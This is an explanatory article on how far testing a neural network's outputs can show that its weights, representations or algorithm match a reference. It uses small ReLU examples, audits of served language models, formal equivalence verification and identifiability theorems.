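# Can testing a neural network's outputs show that its internal components match a reference?

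## What does it mean for two networks to match inside?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input (an image, a sentence, a single number) into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the constants in those steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. Usually, more than one way of doing the arithmetic fits the examples, so two networks can give the same answers but compute them differently.

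Engineers face this question whenever one network serves as a reference and another should be the same, or practically the same. Comparing outputs is the easy check because it doesn't require looking inside either network. How much it proves about the inside depends on what "the same inside" means. The phrase has at least five meanings, and even networks with two neurons can match in one sense but not in another.

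### The parts of a network

Take a network that receives one number x and returns x. Call it A:

A(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x)

The function relu (short for "rectified linear unit") returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so relu(3) = 3 and relu(−3) = 0. Network A has two neurons. One multiplies the input x by 1, the other multiplies it by −1, and both then apply relu. The network multiplies the first result by 1 and the second by −1, then adds them to get its output. These four multipliers are the network's weights. Most networks also add constants, which we can count as weights too. The numbers that the neurons produce for a particular input are their activations. At x = −3 the activations are 0 and 3, so the output is 0 − 3 = −3.

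Neurons that work side by side form a layer, and larger networks stack layers, each taking the previous one's activations as its input. Layers before the output are called "hidden". A layer's representation of an input is the vector of activations it produces for that input, so A's hidden layer represents −3 as (0, 3) and 2 as (2, 0). *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, collects the representations of many inputs into a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The similarity scores it surveys are computed from two such tables.

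A network that chooses among options, such as a language model choosing the next word, ends by computing a score for each option. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula converts them into probabilities. An observer may see all the logits or only the winning option. The winner alone reveals less, because two networks can pick the same winner every time with quite different logits. Language models also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. A module is any block of parts that engineers treat as one unit, such as a head, a layer, or several consecutive layers.

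Three more networks make the comparisons concrete:

- B(x) = relu(x + 1) − 1
- C(x) = ½ relu(2x) − ½ relu(−2x)
- D(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x) + relu(x − 1) − relu(x − 1)

B has a single hidden neuron. When x is at least −1, the relu changes nothing and B returns x, as A does. For smaller x, B always returns −1, so at x = −3 it returns −1 while A returns −3. C is A with the hidden activations doubled and the output weights halved. D is A with two identical extra neurons whose contributions to the output cancel.

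### Five kinds of match

1. Agreement on a test set: the outputs coincide, or nearly do, on a finite list of inputs.
2. Functional equivalence: the outputs coincide on every input in a stated domain, which is how Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, define the term.
3. The same weights up to a symmetry: reordering and rescaling neurons turns one network's weights into the other's.
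4. Linearly equivalent representations: an invertible linear map turns one network's representation of each input into the other's.
5. The same algorithm: both networks carry out the same procedure, under some stated description of it.

With a test set of numbers no smaller than −1, and all real numbers as the domain for everything else, the small networks compare with A like this:

| | B | C | D |
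|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the test set | yes | yes | yes |
| Functional equivalence | no | yes | yes |
| Same weights up to a symmetry | no | yes | no |
| Linearly equivalent hidden layers | no | yes | no |
| Same algorithm | no | yes | depends on the description |

Functionally equivalent networks agree on any test set from the same domain, but agreement on a test set does not prove that networks are functionally equivalent. A million test inputs at −1 or above would not separate A from B, for example, while a single input at −3 does. Klabunde and colleagues note that two classifiers may agree because the test inputs are easy, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to widen any gap between them. Some formal methods can prove equivalence over a whole domain instead of sampling it, but the proof covers only that domain. A and B are functionally equivalent on x ≥ −1, so B is an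 adequate substitute for A if the inputs will never be smaller than that.

The symmetries in the third kind of match are changes that preserve a ReLU network's function whatever weights it starts from. One is reordering: the output is a sum over neurons, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The other is positive rescaling, which *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) derives from the fact that relu(cz) = c·relu(z) for any positive c. A neuron with incoming weight w, added constant b and outgoing weight a contributes a·relu(wx + b) to the output. Multiply w and b by c, divide a by c, and the contribution is

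(a/c)·relu(cwx + cb) = a·relu(wx + b)

C is A with c = 2 for both neurons. Deng and colleagues count d free scaling factors and d! orderings for a hidden layer of d neurons, so ten neurons can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing the output. A check that required identical weights would needlessly reject all but one of them.

Networks whose weights match up to a symmetry therefore compute the same function, but the converse is false. D computes A's function with four hidden neurons, and no reordering or rescaling turns two neurons into four. The converse can fail even when the networks have the same number of neurons. The network relu(x + 1) − relu(−x − 1) − 1 has two hidden neurons and returns x everywhere, as A does, but its neurons switch on and off at x = −1, while A's switch at 0, and rescaling cannot move that point. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) cites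 a classification in which a network's function typically determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling, and the exceptions are cases like A, where several neurons add up to one linear function.

A network's layout, without its weights, determines even less. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity*, a 2026 opinion article, gives the example of a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, which can compute AND, OR or XOR depending on its weights.

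Linear equivalence is a looser standard, requiring only that an invertible linear map turn one network's hidden activations into the other's. Reordering and positively rescaling neurons are such maps, so networks with the same weights up to a symmetry also have linearly equivalent hidden layers. For example, C's activations are twice A's. Many other maps also count, including rotations that mix all the neurons together. One argument for ignoring these differences, which Klabunde and colleagues trace to earlier work, is that a linear layer placed directly afterwards could undo any of them. Linear equivalence also doesn't require matching individual neurons, which helps when a network spreads its features over many neurons at once (superposition).

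D fails even this looser test. A linear map can turn D's representation into A's by dropping two activations, but no linear map can do the reverse, because it would have to produce relu(x − 1) from A's pair of activations. For positive x, that pair is (x, 0), so any linear function of it is a straight line through the origin, whereas relu(x − 1) stays at zero until x = 1 and then rises. Comparing internals can miss a difference if the test inputs are too limited, just as comparing outputs can. If every test input were below 1, the two extra neurons would always output zero, and the tables of activations would show no substantive difference.

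A and D therefore have the same function without linearly equivalent representations. It is just as easy to build two networks with identical hidden representations and different functions. If we keep A's hidden layer but change the second output weight from −1 to 1, the network computes relu(x) + relu(−x), which is the absolute value of x. For the input −3, it outputs 3, while A outputs −3. Klabunde and colleagues state a limited rule that fits this case: when outputs differ, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer can account for the whole difference, as it does here.

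Of the five kinds of match, having the same algorithm is the hardest to define. A splits a number into its positive and negative parts and recombines them. B shifts the number, clips it and shifts it back, so on x ≥ −1 the two reach identical outputs by different procedures. Whether D matches A depends on how D is described. Described as "split and recombine", D does what A does, with some unnecessary parts. Described neuron by neuron, it performs two operations that A lacks. Neither description is wrong. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) use "interpretation" where others would say "algorithm", to show that the answer depends on a chosen level of abstraction. They argue that a definition without such a level leads to pathological results.

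Sun and Toneva's test task shows that networks can be similarly accurate while using different procedures. The network receives ten numbers and must decide whether they are the numbers 1 to 10 in some order. Sun and Toneva wrote six solutions directly into the weights of transformers (the architecture behind current language models). Four solutions sort the list and check the result, and the other two rely on counting to detect duplicates. They then generated 100 variants of each solution, with different architectures and weights but the same procedure, and all 600 networks scored at least 96%. On a yes-or-no question, two networks that are each right at least 96% of the time on the same test must give the same answer at least 92% of the time, so a network that sorts and one that counts could look nearly identical if judged only by their outputs.

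A shared algorithm implies shared outputs only for the behavior that the algorithm's description covers, and only if both networks implement it without errors. It does not obviously imply that any one pair of networks has linearly equivalent representations, because two programs can encode the same intermediate result differently. Sun and Toneva use linear similarity as evidence of a shared algorithm, but they average it over many variants of each network.

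### Who compares networks, and what they can see

The most common reason to compare a network with a reference is compression. Engineers delete weights (pruning) or round them to fewer digits (quantisation), and want to know whether the smaller copy still does what the original did. In distillation, a related method, a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one, and in its basic form the training requires only that the outputs match. Customers who send text to a company's servers want to know whether the replies come from the advertised model or a cheaper substitute. A team may also retrain one module of a network and put it back among unchanged parts.

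These people need different kinds of match. For a compressed copy, functional equivalence on the inputs it will meet may be enough. A retrained module has to work with the modules around it, and for that even having the same weights up to a symmetry can be too weak. C's hidden layer is as good as A's in every respect that the table lists, but attaching A's output weights to it gives relu(2x) − relu(−2x), which is 2x instead of x. The swap works only if the activations are halved first.

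Ways of comparing two networks also differ in the access they require. A customer of a served model can only set inputs and read outputs. Someone with recorded activations can also compare representations. Intervention requires further access, because it means changing something inside the network during a run and observing the output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives two simple examples, setting a neuron to zero and patching in its activation from a different run. An engineer who has the weights can do all of this, since the weights determine every activation and the effect of every intervention.

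Each step up in access can distinguish networks that the step below cannot. Outputs cannot distinguish A, C and D, but recordings of their activations can, because C's activations are doubled and D has two neurons that become active above x = 1. Recordings do not show how those two neurons affect the output, however. A variant of D could give both of them an output weight of 0 instead of 1 and −1, and it would have the same activations and output as D on every input. Setting the first of the two neurons to zero at x = 3 distinguishes the two networks. D's output falls from 3 to 1 because the neurons' contributions no longer cancel, while the variant's output stays at 3.

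He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, found the same ladder in small noisy networks, where they could calculate exactly how much evidence each kind of observation provides. They compared a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, with a one-way chain. Two time steps after an input, the output has the same probabilities in both, so reading it at that moment can't distinguish the networks, however many trials are run. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four. In a five-unit network with two unrecorded units, the data depend only on the product of those two units' reliabilities, so even unlimited recording can't separate candidates with the same product. Setting one of the unrecorded units directly can separate them.

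### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists faced this problem earlier, because they could not directly inspect how people think. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn calls a theory "weakly equivalent" to the person it models if it accounts only for the input-output behaviour observed in the laboratory. A "strongly equivalent" theory is also meant to describe the algorithm that generates the behaviour. His example is arithmetic, which computers do with binary operations quite unlike the method children learn at school. In these terms, two networks are weakly equivalent if their outputs agree on a test set, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm.

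Pylyshyn thought that researchers could infer the algorithm a person uses without examining the brain, by collecting evidence beyond the person's answers. People can think aloud while they solve a problem, which gives evidence of intermediate steps, and researchers can also measure response times. In an experiment by Saul Sternberg, people memorised a few letters, saw one more letter, and pressed a button to show whether it belonged to the set. Their response time rose linearly with the size of the set, at the same rate whether or not the letter was in it. A search that stops as soon as it finds the letter should produce a slope about twice as steep for absent letters as for present ones. Equal slopes therefore suggest that people search the whole list every time, although Pylyshyn adds that disagreements persist.

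That inference assumes that response time measures the number of steps, which needs separate justification. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* goes further and denies that such evidence can decide between computational models at all, unless the states in the models correspond to types of brain state. On that view, mental procedures have to be studied together with the brain. Response times would be of little use for networks like A to D anyway, since each performs the same operations on every input.

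## Can tests on outputs show that two networks compute the same function?

The simplest output-only test runs both networks on the same inputs and counts how often they disagree. As A and B showed, two networks can agree on a million inputs and still compute different functions, though a single disagreement is enough to prove that they differ. How strongly agreement supports equivalence depends on how the tester chose the inputs.

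### Agreement on random inputs

Suppose two networks disagree on a fraction p of the inputs from some source. If a tester draws n inputs independently from that source, the chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 3/n this is about e⁻³, or 5%. If the networks agree on all n inputs, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce at least one disagreement in at least 95% of such tests. Ten thousand agreements lower the bound to 0.03%. A bound of one in a million requires about three million inputs, and no finite number of inputs brings it to zero.

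The formula does not depend on the size of the networks, so the bound is as valid for a large image classifier as for the two-neuron network A. But the test result depends heavily on the distribution of the inputs. Networks A and B from the previous section disagree whenever x is below −1. If the inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 16% of them fall below −1, and twenty inputs will almost certainly expose the difference. With a standard deviation of 0.2, only about one input in 3.5 million falls that low. A test of 10,000 inputs then has a 99.7% chance of finding no disagreement, in which case the tester will report a disagreement rate below 0.03%. That report is correct for the distribution sampled, but it does not apply to inputs that range more widely.

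The bound also doesn't account for the size of a disagreement. B differs from A by 0.001 at x = −1.001 and by 999 at x = −1,000, and each counts as one disagreement.

### Testing a served model against its reference

Language models usually pick each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, using probabilities computed from the logits. The same model can therefore answer the same prompt differently, so counting disagreements no longer shows whether two models differ. To check for a cheaper substitute, a customer has to test whether the text they receive has the same distribution as text from the model they were promised.

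Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this question into a statistical test. The customer collects completions of the same prompts from the provider and from a trusted reference, then estimates a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = (average match within the reference's completions) + (average match within the provider's) − 2 × (average match between the two)

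The match between two completions is the number of positions where they have the same token. If both sources have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. If they differ, completions tend to match others from their own source better, which makes the MMD positive. Estimates from small samples are noisy, so Gao and colleagues measured this noise by comparing the reference with itself 1,000 times. The test rejects equality when the provider's MMD is larger than 95% of the MMDs from those comparisons.

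In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts from Wikipedia, completions of 50 tokens, and an average of ten samples per prompt. The test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real change, had a median of 77.4% across quantised and watermarked versions of five models. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It had more than a 50% chance of detecting 42 steps of further training, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts still came from Wikipedia. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and 11 failed. The outputs of some of those 11 differed more from the outputs of Meta's published weights than an entirely different model's would have.

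However, an MMD of zero does not prove that the distributions are equal, even with unlimited samples. Suppose that the reference answers a prompt with AA or BB, each half the time, and the provider's model answers with AB or BA, each half the time. The two models never give the same answer. Two answers from the same model match in both positions half the time and in neither the other half, so they match in one position on average. An answer from the reference and an answer from the provider's model always match in exactly one position. The MMD is therefore 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, because counting matches position by position ignores which tokens occur together. Gao and colleagues also tried a measure that avoids this problem by counting only identical completions, but in a small sample the same completion may never appear twice.

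The 77.4% figure doesn't hold for every model either. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applied the same test to quantised copies of smaller models and found power below 20%, usually close to 5%, which is about what guessing would achieve at a 5% false positive rate. The same study found large MMD values between instances of the same model running on different software, so failing the test does not prove that a provider substituted another model.

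A dishonest provider can make detection harder by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. If it diverts a tenth of them, the distributions differ by a tenth as much, and the MMD, which is a squared distance, shrinks to a hundredth. The provider could also recognise the test prompts and use the advertised model for those. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that uses prompts resembling ordinary traffic and only one paid reply to each. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model locally, generates many replies to the same prompt, and ranks the provider's reply among them by how unlikely its tokens are under the trusted copy. If the models are the same, the provider's reply is equally likely to land at any rank, so the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. In the paper's comparisons, this test had more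 power than the MMD test for the same number of paid requests, including when the provider mixed two models. The test needs the reference's logits, which limits it to models with published weights.

These tests compare distributions of replies. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts them with checks in which the provider and auditor share a random seed. The auditor can then compare individual tokens instead of looking for a statistical pattern across many replies, but the provider has to cooperate.

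Choosing better prompts can help more than adding samples. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the replies, to zero. On most prompts the model then always begins with the same token, and a slight change to the weights makes no visible difference. But on some prompts two tokens are practically tied for the highest logit, and rounding or server conditions determine which one the model produces. A tiny change to the weights can break such a tie. If the original model produces each of two tokens half the time and the changed model always produces one of them, the test misses the change only if all n samples from the original were that same token, which has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ.

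They tried this on nine open models with small deliberate changes, using five such prompts and three new samples of each. ROC AUC is the chance that a test rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5. Their test reached 0.9 at an estimated $2.20 a year for hourly checks, whereas the MMD test reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. Access to more of the output also helps. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports detecting a single step of further training from the logarithms of the token probabilities, although these vary a little from run to run.

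Identifying a model takes little evidence. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited relays, which resell access to other companies' models. They asked each endpoint five trivial questions, such as to pick a number or colour from a list, 50 times each. For each question, they used a chi-squared test to compare the answer counts with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint. They then combined the five p-values with a formula that gives the smallest the most weight. Among 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average p-value was about 0.5 to 0.6 when the advertised model was answering. When a different model was answering, it was 0.005 for the hardest of the 240 possible substitutions to detect and mostly below 0.001 for the rest.

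Five questions can therefore separate sixteen models, but they provide almost no evidence of whether two models compute the same function. A network trained to imitate the reference's answers to those five questions would presumably pass. Miao and colleagues state that their audit assesses an endpoint's behaviour and does not verify its weights. In their experiments, overriding settings such as the system prompt could also make an unchanged model fail the audit.

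Passing any of these tests means that the data did not give enough reason to reject equality. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) treats such a result as no evidence against the hypothesis, which is weaker than evidence for it. At 77.4% power, an altered model passes more than one audit in five. A tester who wants positive evidence can instead choose a margin, assume that the difference exceeds it, and try to reject that assumption. The 3/n bound works this way, since it rejects every disagreement rate above 3/n, but it applies only to inputs from the same source as the test inputs.

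### Proving equivalence on a whole domain

Formal equivalence checking proves a claim about every input in a domain instead of testing a sample. The verifier uses the weights of both networks, so this is not an output-only test, but its conclusion is only about the outputs. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) uses two definitions of equivalence. Networks f and g are ε-equivalent if ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in the domain, where ‖·‖ is a chosen measure of vector size. They are top-1 equivalent if they give the highest logit to the same option for every x in the domain.

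Neither property implies the other. Logits of (0.50, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50) differ by only 0.01 in each position but have different winners. Doubling all of a network's logits never changes the winner, but it can change the logits by a large amount.

A and B illustrate how a proof works for all inputs from −2 to 2. A verifier that looked at each network separately would find that A's output lies between −2 and 2 and B's between −1 and 2. From those ranges alone, A(x) − B(x) could be anything from −4 to 3, because they don't record that both networks received the same x. The verifier therefore has to analyze the networks together on a shared input. It also splits the domain at the points where neurons switch on or off (0 for A and −1 for B), so that both networks are linear on each piece.

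| Inputs | A(x) | B(x) | A(x) − B(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | x | −1 | x + 1, which lies between −1 and 0 |
| −1 to 0 | x | x | 0 |
| 0 to 2 | x | x | 0 |

Three short calculations, which together cover infinitely many inputs, show that the networks are ε-equivalent on this domain for any ε above 1 and that their outputs are identical for inputs of −1 or greater.

Teuber and colleagues do the same for larger networks. They pass a set of inputs through the reference and split the set at each neuron that is on for some of the inputs and off for others. They then pass each piece through the other network, which may split it further. Both networks are linear on each final piece, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the largest difference between their outputs. Nearly identical networks are hard for this method to handle because their neurons switch at nearly the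 same places, which leaves pieces so thin that rounding errors can make them look empty. The verifier therefore checks each piece at least once in exact arithmetic before discarding it as empty.

The number of pieces is a bigger problem, since each neuron can double it. With 84 neurons, there are 2⁸⁴ combinations of on and off, about 2 × 10²⁵. Most of these combinations never occur for any input, and the number of pieces usually grows far more slowly in practice than in the worst case.

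### Why a fast general method is unlikely

Teuber and colleagues also proved that ε-equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete. A "no" answer therefore has a short proof: a single input on which the outputs are at least ε apart, which anyone can check by running both networks. Deciding whether such an input exists is at least as hard as any other problem whose "no" answers have short proofs.

Their proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, which is deciding whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given list of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. They pair the network with a copy that encodes the constraints, built so that the two outputs differ by at least ε on some input exactly when the constraints can be satisfied. A fast equivalence checker could therefore be used to quickly solve the original problem, and through it every problem in the class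 NP, which includes many scheduling and logic puzzles. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, proved that top-1 equivalence is also coNP-complete.

These results describe the worst case. A network and its lightly compressed copy may be much easier to compare, because most of their weights are nearly equal.

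### Following the difference through the layers

Differential verification, which Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced in 2020, takes advantage of that similarity. Instead of computing the range of each network's output and subtracting at the end, it tracks the difference between the two networks from layer to layer. Let u and v be the activations that enter a layer in the two networks, and let W₁ and W₂ be that layer's weights. Then

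W₁u − W₂v = W₁(u − v) + (W₁ − W₂)v

At the input, u and v are the same, so the first term starts at zero. The second term is small as long as the weights nearly agree. Added constants contribute only their difference. Relu cannot enlarge the gap between two neurons, because relu(a) − relu(b) lies between 0 and a − b.

For example, suppose quantisation changes a weight from 1 to 0.99 and the layer's input lies between 0 and 10. The separate output ranges are then 0 to 10 and 0 to 9.9, which would allow a difference of about 10 in either direction. The formula limits the difference to 0.01 × 10 = 0.1.

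The method pairs neurons by position and needs networks of equal depth. Shuffling the neurons of one network would leave its function unchanged, but the paired weights would no longer be close and the bounds would become loose. This kind of proof is therefore easiest to get when the two networks already resemble each other internally, neuron by neuron. Using the proven equivalence of outputs as evidence about the internals would reverse the reasoning in this case, because the internal similarity made the proof feasible.

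Teuber and colleagues built the method into a tool called VeryDiff. They compared it with α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, and several other tools on aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digit recognition, and classification of particle jets at CERN. In each pair of networks, one was a pruned version of the other, sometimes with further training.

| Task | Property | Proofs by VeryDiff | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
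|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | ε-equivalence | 150 | 121 |
| Handwritten digits | ε-equivalence | 352 | 175 |
| Particle jets | top-1 equivalence at high confidence | 77 | 18 |

VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times faster than α,β-CROWN on the particle-jet problems that both tools solved. For the digit networks, it found fewer counterexamples, 62 compared with 110. These networks are still far smaller than a language model. An earlier method handled pairs of digit networks with a combined 84 ReLU neurons, and engineers prune the CERN networks to meet strict time limits. QEBVerif is a specialised verifier for quantised networks.

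The domains are also small. For the digits, each proof covers either slight changes to one particular image or changes to a few chosen pixels. On large domains, the two networks are usually not top-1 equivalent, because pruning nearly always changes some answers. Differential bounds don't help with top-1 equivalence even on small domains, because the reference's two highest logits may be almost tied at some input, where even a tiny difference between the networks can change which one is highest.

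Teuber and colleagues therefore weakened the property to require the same winner only where the reference gives its own answer a probability of at least δ. At that probability, the highest logit leads every other by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. If every logit differs between the networks by less than half that, about 1.1, the winner cannot change. The weaker property can be proved over larger regions, and the jet proofs cover ranges of several standard features at once. But some of the guarantees are very weak. On three of the networks, both VeryDiff and α,β-CROWN could prove agreement only where the reference was at least 99.99999% confident.

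### From the function to the inside

Even if a verifier overcame all these limits and proved that two networks are exactly equal on every possible input, the proof would show only what the networks compute on that domain. Any claim about their components would need a further argument about which weights can produce that function. For A and the four-neuron network D, equality is easy to prove by hand. The neurons switch at 0 and 1, which divide the number line into three pieces, and both networks return x on each piece. This proof uses all of D's weights, including those of the two extra neurons that cancel each other, but its conclusion would still hold if D did not have those neurons.

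## If two networks compute exactly the same function, what must they share inside?

Suppose a verifier has proved that two networks give the same output on every possible input. In some families of networks, the function then determines every weight up to the known symmetries, but in others the two networks' hidden layers can still have very little in common. Redundant neurons account for much of the difference between these families.

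### Tanh networks

Mathematicians first answered this question for networks that use tanh instead of relu. Tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, its added constant and its outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. Each neuron can be flipped independently, so a layer of ten neurons has 1,024 such sign patterns. Deng and colleagues note that reordering neurons preserves the output with any activation function, but positive rescaling doesn't preserve it with tanh, because tanh(2z) is not 2·tanh(z).

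Sussmann proved in 1992 that reordering neurons and flipping their signs are the only changes that preserve the function of a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons. *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2020) gives one explanation, which is based on subtracting one network from the other. If both compute the same function, the result is a larger tanh network that outputs zero on every input, so its neurons must cancel one another.

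To find out which neurons can cancel, extend the function to complex numbers. A neuron tanh(wx + b) is finite for every real x, but it becomes infinite at the points

x = (−b + iπ(k + ½))/w, for every whole number k

These points, called poles, lie on a vertical line at −b/w, spaced π/|w| apart. For tanh(2x + 1), the line is at −0.5 and the spacing is π/2. The poles determine |w| and b/w but not the sign of w, since tanh(−2x − 1) has the same poles. Neurons with different weights can share some poles, but among neurons on the same line, the one with the largest |w| has a pole that only a neuron with the same w and b, or with both signs flipped, can cancel. If neither network contains such duplicates, the cancelling neuron must be in the other network, so the neurons of the two networks pair off.

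Fefferman pioneered the use of poles in the 1990s and extended the result to many layers, under several conditions. Every neuron had to connect to every neuron in the next layer, and the outputs had to come directly from the last layer. Within a layer, the added constants had to be non-zero and all different. The ratio between two neurons' weights on the same input could not be a simple fraction, which for a layer of ten neurons means any fraction with a denominator up to 10,000. Random real weights almost never break this condition, but an 8-bit quantised layer does, because its weights are small whole numbers times a common step.

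Vlačić and Bölcskei replaced these conditions with two much weaker ones. Every neuron must lie on a path to the output, and no two neurons may receive the same inputs with the same weights and constant, up to a common sign. For tanh networks that meet them, the function determines the architecture as well as the weights, again up to order and sign. The theorem requires the function's values on its entire domain and does not give a method for finding the weights.

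Their proof depends on the fact that a tanh network without such redundancy cannot output zero for every input unless it has no neurons. ReLU networks lack this property, so they need separate theorems. For example, relu(relu(x)) − relu(x) is zero for every x, although its two neurons are in different layers and neither duplicates the other.

### ReLU networks with one hidden layer

*An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) gives an exact condition for when the function of a network with one hidden layer determines its weights. Two hidden neurons are twins if the incoming weights and constant of one are a multiple, positive or negative, of the other's. A network is irreducible if no group of hidden neurons has products of incoming and outgoing weights that add up to zero. The function's values on some bounded set of inputs determine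 the weights, up to reordering and positive rescaling of the hidden neurons, if and only if the network is irreducible and has no twins. This result only compares networks with the same number of hidden neurons. A second theorem shows that the function also determines that number, as long as the other network has no twins or disconnected neurons either.

An example shows why irreducibility matters:

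relu(−x) + relu(x − 1) = relu(x) + relu(1 − x) − 1

Both sides fall to zero at x = 0, stay there until x = 1, and then rise. Each network has two neurons and no twins, but in each the products of incoming and outgoing weights are 1 and −1, which sum to zero. The hidden layers are very different. For inputs between 0 and 1, both neurons in the left network are off, so it represents all those inputs as (0, 0), while the right network represents them as (x, 1 − x). Somebody who recorded the activations could read the exact value of x in this range from the right network but not from the left, although the two networks' outputs never differ.

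The theorem for bounded sets does not cover network A, because A's two neurons are negative twins, with incoming weights of 1 and −1 and constants of zero. The shifted network relu(x + 1) − relu(−x − 1) − 1 computes the same function as A and is not a reordered or rescaled copy of it, but it needs an added constant at the output. Stock and Gribonval show that among two-neuron networks without an output constant, the function on the whole number line determines A's weights up to order and rescaling. C is such a network, so it must be a reordered or rescaled copy of A.

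D is an exception because its two extra neurons switch on for the same inputs, and the products of their weights, 1 and −1, sum to zero. Moving the point where both switch on from 1 to 5 does not change D's function, because relu(x − 5) − relu(x − 5) is also zero everywhere. Even a tester who knew that D had four hidden neurons could not recover its weights from its function.

What two networks must share also depends on the range of inputs over which they agree. On the entire number line, the absolute value function determines the weights of relu(x) + relu(−x). On inputs from −10 to 10, however, the network 2·relu(x) + relu(10 − x) − 10 gives the same outputs with different neurons. Their outputs differ only above 10. At x = 12, for example, the first returns 12 and the second returns 14. The same problem arises for any bounded range a tester chooses, because replacing both 10s in the second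 network with a large enough number makes the two networks agree across that range.

### Deeper ReLU networks

Each neuron in a ReLU network adds creases to the function at the inputs where it switches on or off. A first-layer neuron's crease is flat. It is a point if the network has one input, a line if it has two, and a hyperplane in general. Creases from later layers can bend where they cross creases from earlier layers. A tester who finds the creases can work out the weights that produced them.

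Rolnick and Kording (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, used this to build a method that often recovers a network's weights, up to order and rescaling, from its outputs at carefully chosen inputs. Stock and Gribonval also cite an attack by Carlini and colleagues that recovers a remote model's weights to floating-point precision using only queries. So in favourable cases, testing only a network's outputs can reveal practically everything inside it.

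Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give explicit conditions for when this is possible in principle. Their theorem compares two fully connected networks with the same number of layers and the same number of neurons in each. If the networks agree on some set of inputs, and both meet the following conditions there, their weights match up to order and positive rescaling:

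1. In each hidden layer, no neuron's incoming weights are a linear combination of the other neurons' incoming weights. A layer therefore cannot have more neurons than the layer before it.
2. Every neuron switches on or off somewhere inside the range of values that its layer receives, and not only at the edge.
3. Wherever a neuron switches, the switch affects the network's output.
4. The creases from later layers never cover a complete hyperplane within that range, so a tester could not mistake them for the crease of an earlier neuron.

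Networks A and B agree on x ≥ −1. On this domain, A fails the first condition because it has two hidden neurons but only one input, and B fails the second because its only neuron switches at −1, the edge of the domain.

The second condition also means that the observed inputs must fill a region, so no finite test set is enough for this theorem. Stock and Gribonval prove a weaker result for finite sets. If a one-hidden-layer network has no twins or disconnected neurons, a suitable finite set of inputs can rule out every nearby choice of weights except rescaled copies. The same set may not rule out distant choices, as with the two networks with the flat stretch between 0 and 1. When the conditions of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues hold, networks that agree on one small region have matching weights, so they also agree on every input outside that region.

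### The same function with different similarities

These theorems depend on the creases or poles that an activation function creates. Without an activation function, individual neurons leave no such trace. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, used this simpler setting to calculate how much freedom the hidden layer has. Their networks multiply the input by one table of weights, W₁, and the result by another, W₂:

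h = W₁x, y = W₂h

Take any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output stays the same because the two changes cancel:

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂(Q⁻¹Q)W₁ = W₂W₁

The hidden representation, however, changes from h to Qh. Researchers often describe a representation by the similarity between each pair of inputs, measured as the inner product of their hidden vectors. If the columns of H are the hidden vectors, the matrix of similarities is HᵀH. After the change, it is HᵀQᵀQH. This equals HᵀH for every H only if QᵀQ is the identity matrix, which means Q is a rotation or a reflection.

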